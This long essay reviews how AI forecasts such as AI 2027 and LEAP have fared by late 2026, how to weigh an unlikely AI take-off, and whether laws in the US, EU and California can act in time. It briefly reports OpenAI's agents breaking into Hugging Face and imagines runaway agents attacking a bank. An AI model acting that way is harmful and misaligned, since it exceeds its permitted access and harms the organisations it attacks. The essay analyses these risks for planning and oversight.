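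LEAP's panel did only slightly better. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that implies about 6% in the first year, which is when it happened. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

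Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### What company leaders said

When AI company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher, counting only the Olympiad gold medal as a hit among the five prominent predictions it had settled by September. The four it counts as misses are Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's forecast that it would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year.

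The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the hit is about a mathematics contest, while three of the four misses are about jobs. Amodei's forecast, unlike Musk's, also came fairly close to Todd's rule, at least inside his own company, where AI was writing over 80% of approved code by May 2026.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. It is too early to judge the boldest predictions. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman said AI with general human-level ability would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier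 trends continued.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers for its authors to grade it, and they have done so several times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity changed in reality with how fast it changed in the scenario. A score of 100% means that it changed as fast as predicted, and 50% means that it changed half as fast.

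OpenAI's valuation rose at roughly a third of the pace the scenario predicted. It was $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. The scenario had leading companies reaching $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion by the end of the year against a predicted $18 billion.

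*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* then grouped the scores into categories and combined the categories, which gave 58–66%, or "roughly 65%". Combining the 15 individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A footnote explains that the authors rejected this method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they cared more about what AI could do. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, a range that reflects different choices of measures and ways of combining them, not a margin of error.

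In the story, take-off starts about 21 months after publication and ends in superintelligence after about 32. Dividing these times by the actual pace of progress, as a share of the story's pace, gives new dates. At 65%, take-off would start after 32 months, in December 2027, and end after 49, in May 2029. At 90%, it would start in March 2027 and end in spring 2028. The authors expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow, so in February they moved their adjusted estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

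A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The scenario depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, that had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. The project answered that its starting estimate had been too high, because it wrote *AI 2027* before METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced programmers down. That explanation is fair, but it means the scenario was wrong about this speed-up from the start.

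Nine months later, in November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that AI was accelerating progress by as much as *AI 2027* depicts for five months after that date. If METR is right, this measure has gone from being the furthest behind the scenario to being ahead of it. Revising one estimate can therefore change how accurate *AI 2027* looks more than a year of benchmark scores can.

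The story's descriptions have held up unevenly. Coding agents took off roughly as described, and the models became good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code. But the leading company in the story is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors later estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. In the story, China also merges its leading AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but the authors acknowledged in August that this did not seem to have happened.

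### Four revisions

The *AI 2027* forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder, except that the first row uses slightly different milestones and the last row is for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is harder to build.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | |
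| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | New model, slightly slower progress than expected |
| April 2, 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| August 16, 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 10, 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. Time horizons were growing faster on METR's new tasks, and the latest models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reduction alone brings the date forward by about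 1.6 doublings, or six months.

In August the group described its forecast timelines as slightly shorter and somewhat more reliable. Kokotajlo had estimated the date from time horizons, from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and he was a bit more confident because all three methods gave similar answers. But he had supplied the guesses behind all three, and the group accepted that its members might have leaned unconsciously towards answers they already believed. Less than three months later, it concluded that even his forecast had been too slow.

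Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. All three of the group's revisions in 2026 went in the same direction. That could be chance, or the group may have reacted too little to new evidence each time.

### More cautious forecasts

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own dates to the research behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasters expected superhuman coders in 2032, later than any of the scenario's authors did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. The authors' own dates moved closer to FutureSearch's during 2025, but later became earlier again.

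In April 2026 FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its date from 2032 to 2031. A year had passed since the earlier forecast, so the expected wait fell from about seven years to five. The reviewer still considers the obstacles real but questions whether they will "really slow down development that much". Two events had come uncomfortably close to the story. Anthropic wouldn't release a model because it was so good at hacking, and the government fought with an AI company over safety. The parallels are loose, though. In the story, a company sidelines individual employees who sympathize with AI safety, whereas in reality the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic itself. The reviewer admits that he can't measure how many of the details were right.

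Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described the next five years one by one, and correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. It wrongly predicted that AI would make propaganda much more powerful. Kokotajlo has said that the essay's forecasts were easier to make than those in *AI 2027*, because they were mostly about ordinary growth in AI's abilities and what society would do with them.

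Official scenarios can become outdated quickly. The British Government Office for Science wrote its first set in 2023, intending it to be useful until 2030. It published the set in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later, in June 2026. Nobody can score the scenarios as forecasts, but the office's revisions show which parts still held.

The office kept its 2023 list of uncertainties almost unchanged: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. The evidence behind the list went out of date much faster. In 2023 AI systems were chatbots that answered questions, and by 2026 they were agents that could plan and carry out long tasks. METR's time horizon had gone from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had ended America's uncontested lead. Washington had also moved from prioritizing safety to prioritizing growth.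 The 2023 scenarios would have served a department reasonably well in deciding which questions to ask, but their picture of AI was badly out of date by 2026.

### Three recurring errors

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too slow mainly because he often predicted something halfway between the old rate of progress and the faster rate that began in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. Cotra similarly raised her time-horizon forecast only slightly above the old trend in January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland still gives more weight than Kokotajlo to growth settling at a rate in between, which is one reason his dates are later.

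Suppose the old doubling time is 196 days, the new one is 105, and a forecaster assumes a number of doublings per year halfway between the two trends. If the fast trend continues, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 1.7 after one year and more than five after three. Using the midpoint is reasonable when both trends are equally likely, but the forecast's range should be wide enough to include both.

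The second error is treating every percentage point as equal progress. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, which Todd realized too late. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so it helps to use odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share failed. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, which is roughly five doublings of the odds. Adding percentage points at that rate for another nine months gives 70%, while doubling the odds at the same rate gives about 90%. The actual score was 94%.

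This example has a lucky starting point, just before OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24%. Starting from 24% would have given a forecast of only 55%. The choice of scale matters, but it can't correct for measuring the trend from an unlucky point.

The third error is expecting effects on the wider economy too soon, and it is more common among people who build AI than among forecasters in general. Revenue is the exception, and almost everyone's forecasts for it were too low. Companies can buy AI as soon as it is useful, but they take much longer to reorganize their staff around it. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, projected that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies combined, may turn out too high.

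### The same surge, scored many times

These scorecards contain far fewer independent tests than they seem to. A model that does well at mathematics usually does well at coding too, so a forecaster who missed the acceleration of 2025 and 2026 would have been wrong on most of the questions. Todd's review covers only 18 months, and anyone who always predicted faster progress would have scored very well over that period. Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows that this approach can fail.

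Reviewers also choose what to score, and Todd and the AI Futures Project were grading themselves. In autumn 2025 an outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that events were running only about one month behind the scenario, while the AI Futures Project's own grading a few months later gave 65%. A 2026 scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. LEAP avoids some of this by fixing its questions in advance, but its results are still easy to misread. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and it corrected the wording after readers complained.

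Accuracy so far is also a poor guide to who is right about the longer term. In the 2022 tournament, people's scores on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. The take-off in *AI 2027* begins in 2027, so all of the scenario's predictions graded so far are about the period before it. Kokotajlo has said that it would be a huge achievement if the scenario looked as accurate in 2029 as his 2021 essay did when *AI 2027* came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a new set of LEAP questions on the mechanism behind a take-off, which is how AI might speed up its own development.

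## How much weight an unlikely take-off deserves

An AI take-off has never happened, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting one. Forecasters still have to give a take-off some probability, and anyone planning for the next three years has to decide how much action that probability justifies.

### Where the fat tail comes from

Suppose a forecaster expects some measure of AI capability, such as the time horizon, to double eight times in 36 months. The forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two doublings, so about two thirds of the probability lies between six doublings (one every 183 days) and ten (one every 110 days). This amount of doubt is realistic, because METR's data give doubling times from 105 to 196 days depending on the period fitted.

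| Point in the forecast | Doublings | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5th percentile | 4.1 | 17-fold |
| Median | 8 | 256-fold |
| Mean | 9.4 | about 670-fold |
| 97.5th percentile | 11.9 | nearly 4,000-fold |

The forecast is symmetrical when measured in doublings, but the range of gains extends much further above the median than below it. If the gains themselves followed a bell curve with the same median and low end, the high end would be about 495-fold. The forecast's high end is almost eight times that. The distribution therefore has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest.

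The mean is the median multiplied by e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the gain. Here s is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39, which makes the mean 2.6 times the median. About three-quarters of outcomes fall below the mean, and the top tenth contribute more than half of it. If the harm AI could do grew in proportion to its capability, most of the expected harm would also come from that unlikely top tenth.

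The tail also gets fatter with time. In this example, the 97.5th percentile is 2.5 times the median after one year and 15 times the median after three. These figures assume that growth continues at one constant rate, which the forecaster doesn't know for certain. If fast and slow years came at random, the errors would partly cancel and the ratio after three years would be only about five. The faster growth that began in 2024 has persisted, so the first assumption looks closer to the truth.

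A feedback loop adds another tail that no fitted trend includes. In the feedback equation, growth accelerates if AI adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose such a loop would produce 20 doublings in three years, about a million-fold gain. That is six standard deviations above the forecaster's median, so the bell curve gives it a one-in-a-billion chance. People who take a take-off seriously instead base its probability on an argument about how AI research works, and add it as a separate possibility.

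Adding the loop to the forecast changes the mean far more than the median. With a 10% chance of the loop and a 90% chance of the old trend, the median gain rises from 256-fold to about 310-fold, while the mean rises from 670-fold to more than 100,000-fold. Nearly all of that increase in the mean depends on two guesses, the 10% chance and the 20 doublings. If the loop produced 17 doublings instead, the mean would be about 14,000-fold. The mean is a poor basis for planning because it is so sensitive to guesses about a case nobody has observed.

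In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project forecast progress through 2026 mostly by extending straight trend lines for compute, algorithms and benchmarks. It said its forecasts were much less certain after that because it expected AI's own research to start changing those trends from 2027. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. The group thought this stage could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

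### How a careful model missed the tail

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts. Less than three months later, they inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which had a probability of less than 4% even in their most aggressive distribution.

The model's simulations use different parameters but the same equations, so the spread of results reflects uncertainty about the parameters, not the equations. If the model omits something important, running more simulations won't correct the omission.

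One of the August improvements, simulating the time needed to train each new model, made the fastest outcomes less likely in the forecast. The correction was reasonable, but Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, noted that the input data did not properly account for a rumoured backlog of untapped gains from pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He thought this might produce faster-than-trend progress in 2026.

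The agreement among Kokotajlo's three methods, which made him a bit more confident, is weak evidence about the tails. The methods differ mainly in how they set the capability needed for an Automated Coder. They then feed into the same model, so a faulty assumption in that model would affect all three.

The forecasters allowed for errors they couldn't identify, though mostly in one direction. The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and cut them to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland also moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes, partly because the same adjustment had worked well for him in 2025. Both shortened the stage after the Automated Coder, mainly because AI might also automate work on chips. An unknown mistake can make a forecast too slow as easily as too fast, so allowing for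 one should usually make both very early and very late dates more likely.

An outsider can allow for this with simple arithmetic. Suppose that in August someone was 80% sure the model was sound, and thought a 1.7-fold speed-up had a 20% chance if the model was not sound. Their overall probability of the speed-up should have been 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the speed-up then happens, their confidence in the model should fall from 80% to 3.2/7.2, or about 44%.

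It should fall by less if they doubt that the speed-up was 1.7-fold. That doubt is reasonable, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic redacted.

### A likely year mistaken for a prediction

Readers can also overlook the less likely outcomes that a forecast includes. *AI 2027* sets its story in the most likely year, not the median year. Kokotajlo, who wrote it with Lifland and others, had a median of 2027 for AI at the level of top experts when work on the first draft began in January 2024. By publication his median was later, and Lifland's was 2031.

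A story needs specific dates, so this choice is defensible. But putting the year in the title made it look like a prediction, and in November 2025 the group added a note to the front page to explain the difference.

The AI Futures Project found three kinds of mistake in press coverage of its newer forecasts. Some newspapers compared the group's old mode with a different statistic. The group accepts some of the blame for this, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. Articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror treated the default forecast on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's numbers.

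The other statistic in that comparison was the arrival date that results from setting every parameter to its median, which can differ greatly from the median arrival date. Suppose two obstacles stand in the way of a milestone, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years to overcome. The median for each is two years, so setting both to their medians gives a total of four years. But of the nine equally likely combinations, five take at least ten years, and the median total is ten.

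The group's November update is easy to misread in the same way. Its full title ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the text gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows things down.

### Four futures without probabilities

The OECD's paper, like the British scenarios, avoids such problems by giving no probabilities. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict AI progress. An annex does quantify the four scenarios, using rules for how the time horizon grows.

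The table's last column applies those rules to GPT-5, released in August 2025, which could complete 26-minute software tasks with 80% success. The rules assume a starting doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Rule | Task length at 80% success, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | about 12 hours |
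| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | about 150 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | more than a month |

The paper caps its extrapolation at one month because it considers longer time horizons meaningless. This is a calendar month of about 730 hours, more than four times METR's working month. Without the cap, the accelerating rule would give about 84,000 hours, or 42 working years. The cap is sensible, but it leaves the scenario with the most serious consequences with the least definite number.

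The 10% figure is, in the paper's words, "relatively arbitrary", and the date depends heavily on it. If each doubling is 10% faster than the last, AI reaches the level of the accelerating scenario in 2030. The date changes to 2027 if each doubling is 30% faster, 2034 if it is 3% faster, and 2037 if there is no acceleration. The paper applied its rules to seven kinds of task because progress varies so much between them. The time horizon for self-driving cars was doubling only every 20 months, while the one for mathematics was doubling in under three months.

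By May 2026 the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. Under the accelerating rule it would have been a little over an hour by then, and the paper's stalling scenario levels off at only 52 minutes. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, but an adjustment of that size is too small to explain the difference. AI progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than the paper describes.

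### A German outlook with probabilities

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for decision-makers, covers the 36 months from 2026 to 2029 and does give probabilities. In the version of August 2026 they are:

- Plateau, 5%: AI improves only marginally, and most change comes from wider use of what already exists.
- Continued pace, 50%: AI keeps improving at roughly the speed of recent years.
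- Accelerated pace, 45%: gains compound, and AI may begin to automate research and development.

The institute defines these projections only by how fast capabilities improve, and treats policy and adoption as consequences. It tracks four things that could change the probabilities: new designs for AI systems, the reliability of agents, robotics, and AI's contribution to its own development. It regards the last as the likely "swing factor" between continued and accelerated progress. AI-based tools gather the evidence and human experts review it.

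The outlook describes itself as "not a prediction", but a 45% probability is one. Probabilities let the institute sort its 33 proposed measures by how likely they are to be needed, which it couldn't do with a list of equally "plausible" futures. Twenty are worth doing in any case, such as training public servants to use AI. Eight are for any future except a plateau, so they have a 95% chance of being needed. Five are for the accelerated case alone, including emergency tax plans and ways for governments to intervene quickly.

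The categories are imprecise. "Accelerated pace" covers everything from moderately compounding gains to a full take-off, so 45% is not the institute's probability of a take-off. "The pace of recent years" is also ambiguous, because growth since 2024 has been nearly twice as fast as the average since 2019. If time horizons keep doubling every 105 days until 2029, one reviewer could call that continued progress and another acceleration.

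Leaving probabilities out stops officials from dismissing a scenario because someone labelled it 5%, or from mistaking a committee's guess for a measurement. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives another reason for caution about probabilities. The best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by extending technical trends, but what happens with AI increasingly depends on politics, economics and culture, which they have forecast less well. In Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, for instance, the technical forecasts held up and most of the political and cultural ones did not.

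This argument is strongest for scenarios that combine capabilities with politics, as the British ones do. It is weaker against estimating the probability of a given speed of technical progress, although a government that controlled the pace of AI development would affect that speed too. On balance, publishing rough probabilities with clear definitions seems better. "Plausible" can mean 2% or 40%, and a finance ministry dividing a budget between scenarios must weight them, even if it doesn't write the weights down.

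### When a 5–10% case should drive planning

A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the probability of needing it multiplied by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a government could reduce the damage from a take-off by $50 billion if it spent $1 billion on monitoring, trained staff and emergency plans. The break-even probability is 1/50, or 2%, so a 5% chance of a take-off would justify the spending. If the same spending would reduce the damage by only $5 billion, the break-even probability is 20%. How well a precaution works can therefore matter more than whether the right probability is 5% or 10%.

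How much weight an unlikely take-off deserves also depends on how long it takes to prepare. A government should plan for one now if preparation would take longer than the warning is likely to last. If it could prepare after a take-off had visibly begun, it would do better to wait and save the money in the cases where none came. appliedAI reserves five measures for its accelerated case, but officials would be wrong to read that label as permission to wait. A mechanism for intervening within weeks is useful only if AI advances rapidly, but a government would have to build it before knowing whether that was happening.

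Some preparations can wait for an agreed trigger, if people can recognize it in time. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI is dramatically accelerating the company's progress. The threshold is met when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report and the policy and concluded that the company had already met it. A plan that depends on a trigger therefore needs someone with the authority to declare that the trigger has been reached.

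A Redwood Research article estimated a roughly 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, the date in some of Anthropic's predictions, and still described society as massively underprepared for the risks of such systems. These views are consistent because a 6% chance of something that could be disastrous is large by the standards of most safety planning, and much of the preparation would still be useful if the AI arrived in 2030.

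Few forecasters in this debate still put the chance of a take-off as low as 5–10%. Ege Erdil, one of the more sceptical, gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance. A forecast of 5–10% implies that even his estimate is two to four times too high.

### Why not plan for every imaginable catastrophe?

Multiplying probabilities by stakes goes wrong when the stakes have no limit. Philosophers call one version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, so he offers a larger one. He can always name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however small a probability you give his story.

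Planners who let the worst imaginable outcome decide everything have the same problem, because whoever tells the most extreme story controls the budget. If one person imagines that developing AI leads to extinction by some obscure route, another can imagine that delaying AI prevents a discovery that would have saved humanity from a plague. Without evidence about either, any calculation comparing them depends only on what each person imagined.

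A scenario can be very unlikely and still deserve weight, provided that evidence could raise or lower its probability. Aviation engineers can work to their one-in-a-billion limit because they can estimate such risks from the failure rates of parts. Forecasters who make hundreds of predictions can also learn whether events they gave a 5% chance happen about one time in 20. But nobody can learn from experience to tell one in a million from one in a billion when predicting things that have never happened.

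A take-off within three years passes this test. Researchers have proposed a mechanism and tried to measure whether it is strong enough, with some estimates above the required strength and others below it. METR's finding is evidence for a take-off, and the steady progress that Google DeepMind reported in October is some evidence against it. A scenario in which AI discovers new physics next year and accidentally destroys the galaxy doesn't pass, so a planner can ignore it without calculating its expected harm.

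### Plans for 2027 and for later

The pseudonymous critic titotal, who wrote a long attack on the *AI 2027* timelines model, advised readers to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that would backfire if they turned out to be badly wrong. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. Both points are sound, because a rough model can improve someone's estimate and still leave it too unreliable to bet everything on.

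Mowshowitz applies a similar idea to 2027. He thinks it is unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of its future by the end of that year, so he considers a plan that assumes there is more time a bad one. He thinks a plan is also bad if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He argues that under exponential growth, small differences in acceleration produce large differences in dates, and that past observations are too noisy to settle the timing.

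An invented example shows how far this can settle disagreements about probability. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| Plan | Take-off in 2027 | Take-off later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Assume there is plenty of time | 100 | 0 |
| Stake everything on 2027 | 40 | 30 |
| Prepare for 2027, with a fallback | 50 | 5 |

The third plan has the lowest expected loss for any probability of a 2027 take-off between about 9% and 71%, even though it is never the best plan in hindsight. Someone who puts the probability at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% disagree strongly about AI, but they should choose the same plan. At 5%, the plan that assumes there is plenty of time has a slightly lower expected loss. If the loss from preparing when no take-off happens is 2 instead of 5, the lower limit falls to about 4%, so someone at 5% should prepare too.

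Individuals face the same choice on a smaller scale. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance of a take-off in 2027 might reasonably move to more urgent work this year. But it would be a mistake for them to spend their pension on the same grounds, because they will need it in the other 70% of cases.

Preparations that would halve the loss are hard to find. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. His answer is "We need more time", and getting it would take collective action by the AI companies or governments.

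## Can governance act within three years?

Governments produced many plans for AI in 2026 but very few laws. In early December, nearly five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress still hadn't passed a law on the most capable AI systems. Several bills would let officials slow AI development, but most of their powers would begin after AI had taken over AI research, if the fastest forecasts are right.

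### From proposal to enforcement

The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose AI models until August 2026, more than five years later. Lawmakers rushed to cover generative models after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission has proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the act doesn't limit how fast they improve their models.

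California moved much faster by passing a less demanding law. Its governor vetoed an ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators then put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency. California lawmakers took this approach in SB 53, introduced in early 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

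On December 7, California legislators introduced bills that go much further. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to companies that spend over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Its two main limits would start on April 1, 2027. A company could use only a set percentage of its compute to develop better AI, and would have to wait for a set period before using a new model in that work (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The state could also limit how quickly capabilities grow (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Mowshowitz endorses the bill, though a year ago he would have been too worried about clumsy implementation to do so. Lifland and his colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, also support it.

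According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the April date is only 115 days after the bill's introduction, and the legislature doesn't start work in earnest until January 4. California laws normally take effect the following January, so legislators would have to pass the bill as an urgent measure to meet the April date, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

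### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main power | Who tests models | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | None directly |
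| MONITOR Act | License advanced models, which would need approval before release | Independent organizations | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Set safety standards and block models that fail them | Government evaluators inside the companies | Caps on growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |

A take-off could happen entirely inside a company, where a licence to release a model would not apply. Anthropic's researchers already use models that the public can't. The SAFE AI Act would make companies test a model before using it internally. It would also let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think amounts to a power to ban fully automated research.

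The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about 18-fold in that time. Officials who wrote detailed tests when the law passed would be applying them to very different AI by the time those measures took effect.

Some delay is hard to avoid because a regulator has to hire people who can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a check before release is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would run it. The paper suggests that, because there are only about five leading companies to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

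Congress can draft bills quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the first FRONTIER Act appeared in July, seven weeks after the Great American AI Act, the long discussion draft it came from. The July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The November revision sets a federal minimum instead. But it has lost its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, and only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on January 3 has to start again.

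### The laws beside the forecasts

This timeline shows the proposals alongside three forecasts. The fast forecast is from the AI Futures Project and assumes no deliberate slowdown. The other two start with METR's time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and extend it until it reaches a working year. The horizon doubles every 131 days in the trend forecast and every 196 days in the slow one.

| Date | Government | AI |
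|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | White House deadline for companies to hire outside safety auditors | |
| April 1, 2027 | SB 27's limits begin, if California passes it in time | |
| During 2027 | | Fast: a SAR probably arrives |
| September 2028 | Most SAFE AI Act measures begin, if it becomes law in March 2027 | Trend: a working-year time horizon |
| June 2029 | The same, if it becomes law in December 2027 | |
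| December 2029 | | Slow: a working-year time horizon |

The table shows which laws could matter under each forecast, but not how far apart the forecasts are, because a working-year horizon on software tasks and a SAR are different milestones. If the fast forecast is right, only emergency powers, presidential action and California's bills could take effect before AI takes over AI research. If the trend holds, a federal law would have to pass by the spring of 2027 to be in operation by the time AI can do year-long tasks. In the slow case, Congress could wait until the middle of 2028 to pass one.

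Federal law could also remove the fastest option, state legislation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI development for three years after it passed. If Congress enacted it in early 2027, states could not regulate AI development until 2030. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the bill the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but thinks this provision makes it harmful overall.

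### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. Axios reported that the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after the September summit. A White House fact sheet records these steps, and Amodei (2026) welcomes them as a hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The November meeting in Shenzhen led to bigger claims but less in writing. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account they should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements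 released afterwards.

A hotline could be very useful if, for example, an American company's runaway agents attacked a Chinese bank and Washington needed to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But neither the hotline nor a rule about military decisions limits how fast anyone develops AI. A pacing agreement would need a way to check that both sides had slowed down, and the two governments have announced nothing of that kind.

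### Anthropic crosses its own line

Anthropic originally pledged in its safety policy to stop training if AI reached certain capabilities and the company couldn't be sure the model was safe. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

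The policy still has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic found that readers could take the wording in version 3.0 to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. By Cotra's equal-weight formula, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up discovery by only about 40%, and Anthropic's staff were already reporting a twofold gain in productivity in February. The policy now uses overall progress in capabilities, which is the harder test.

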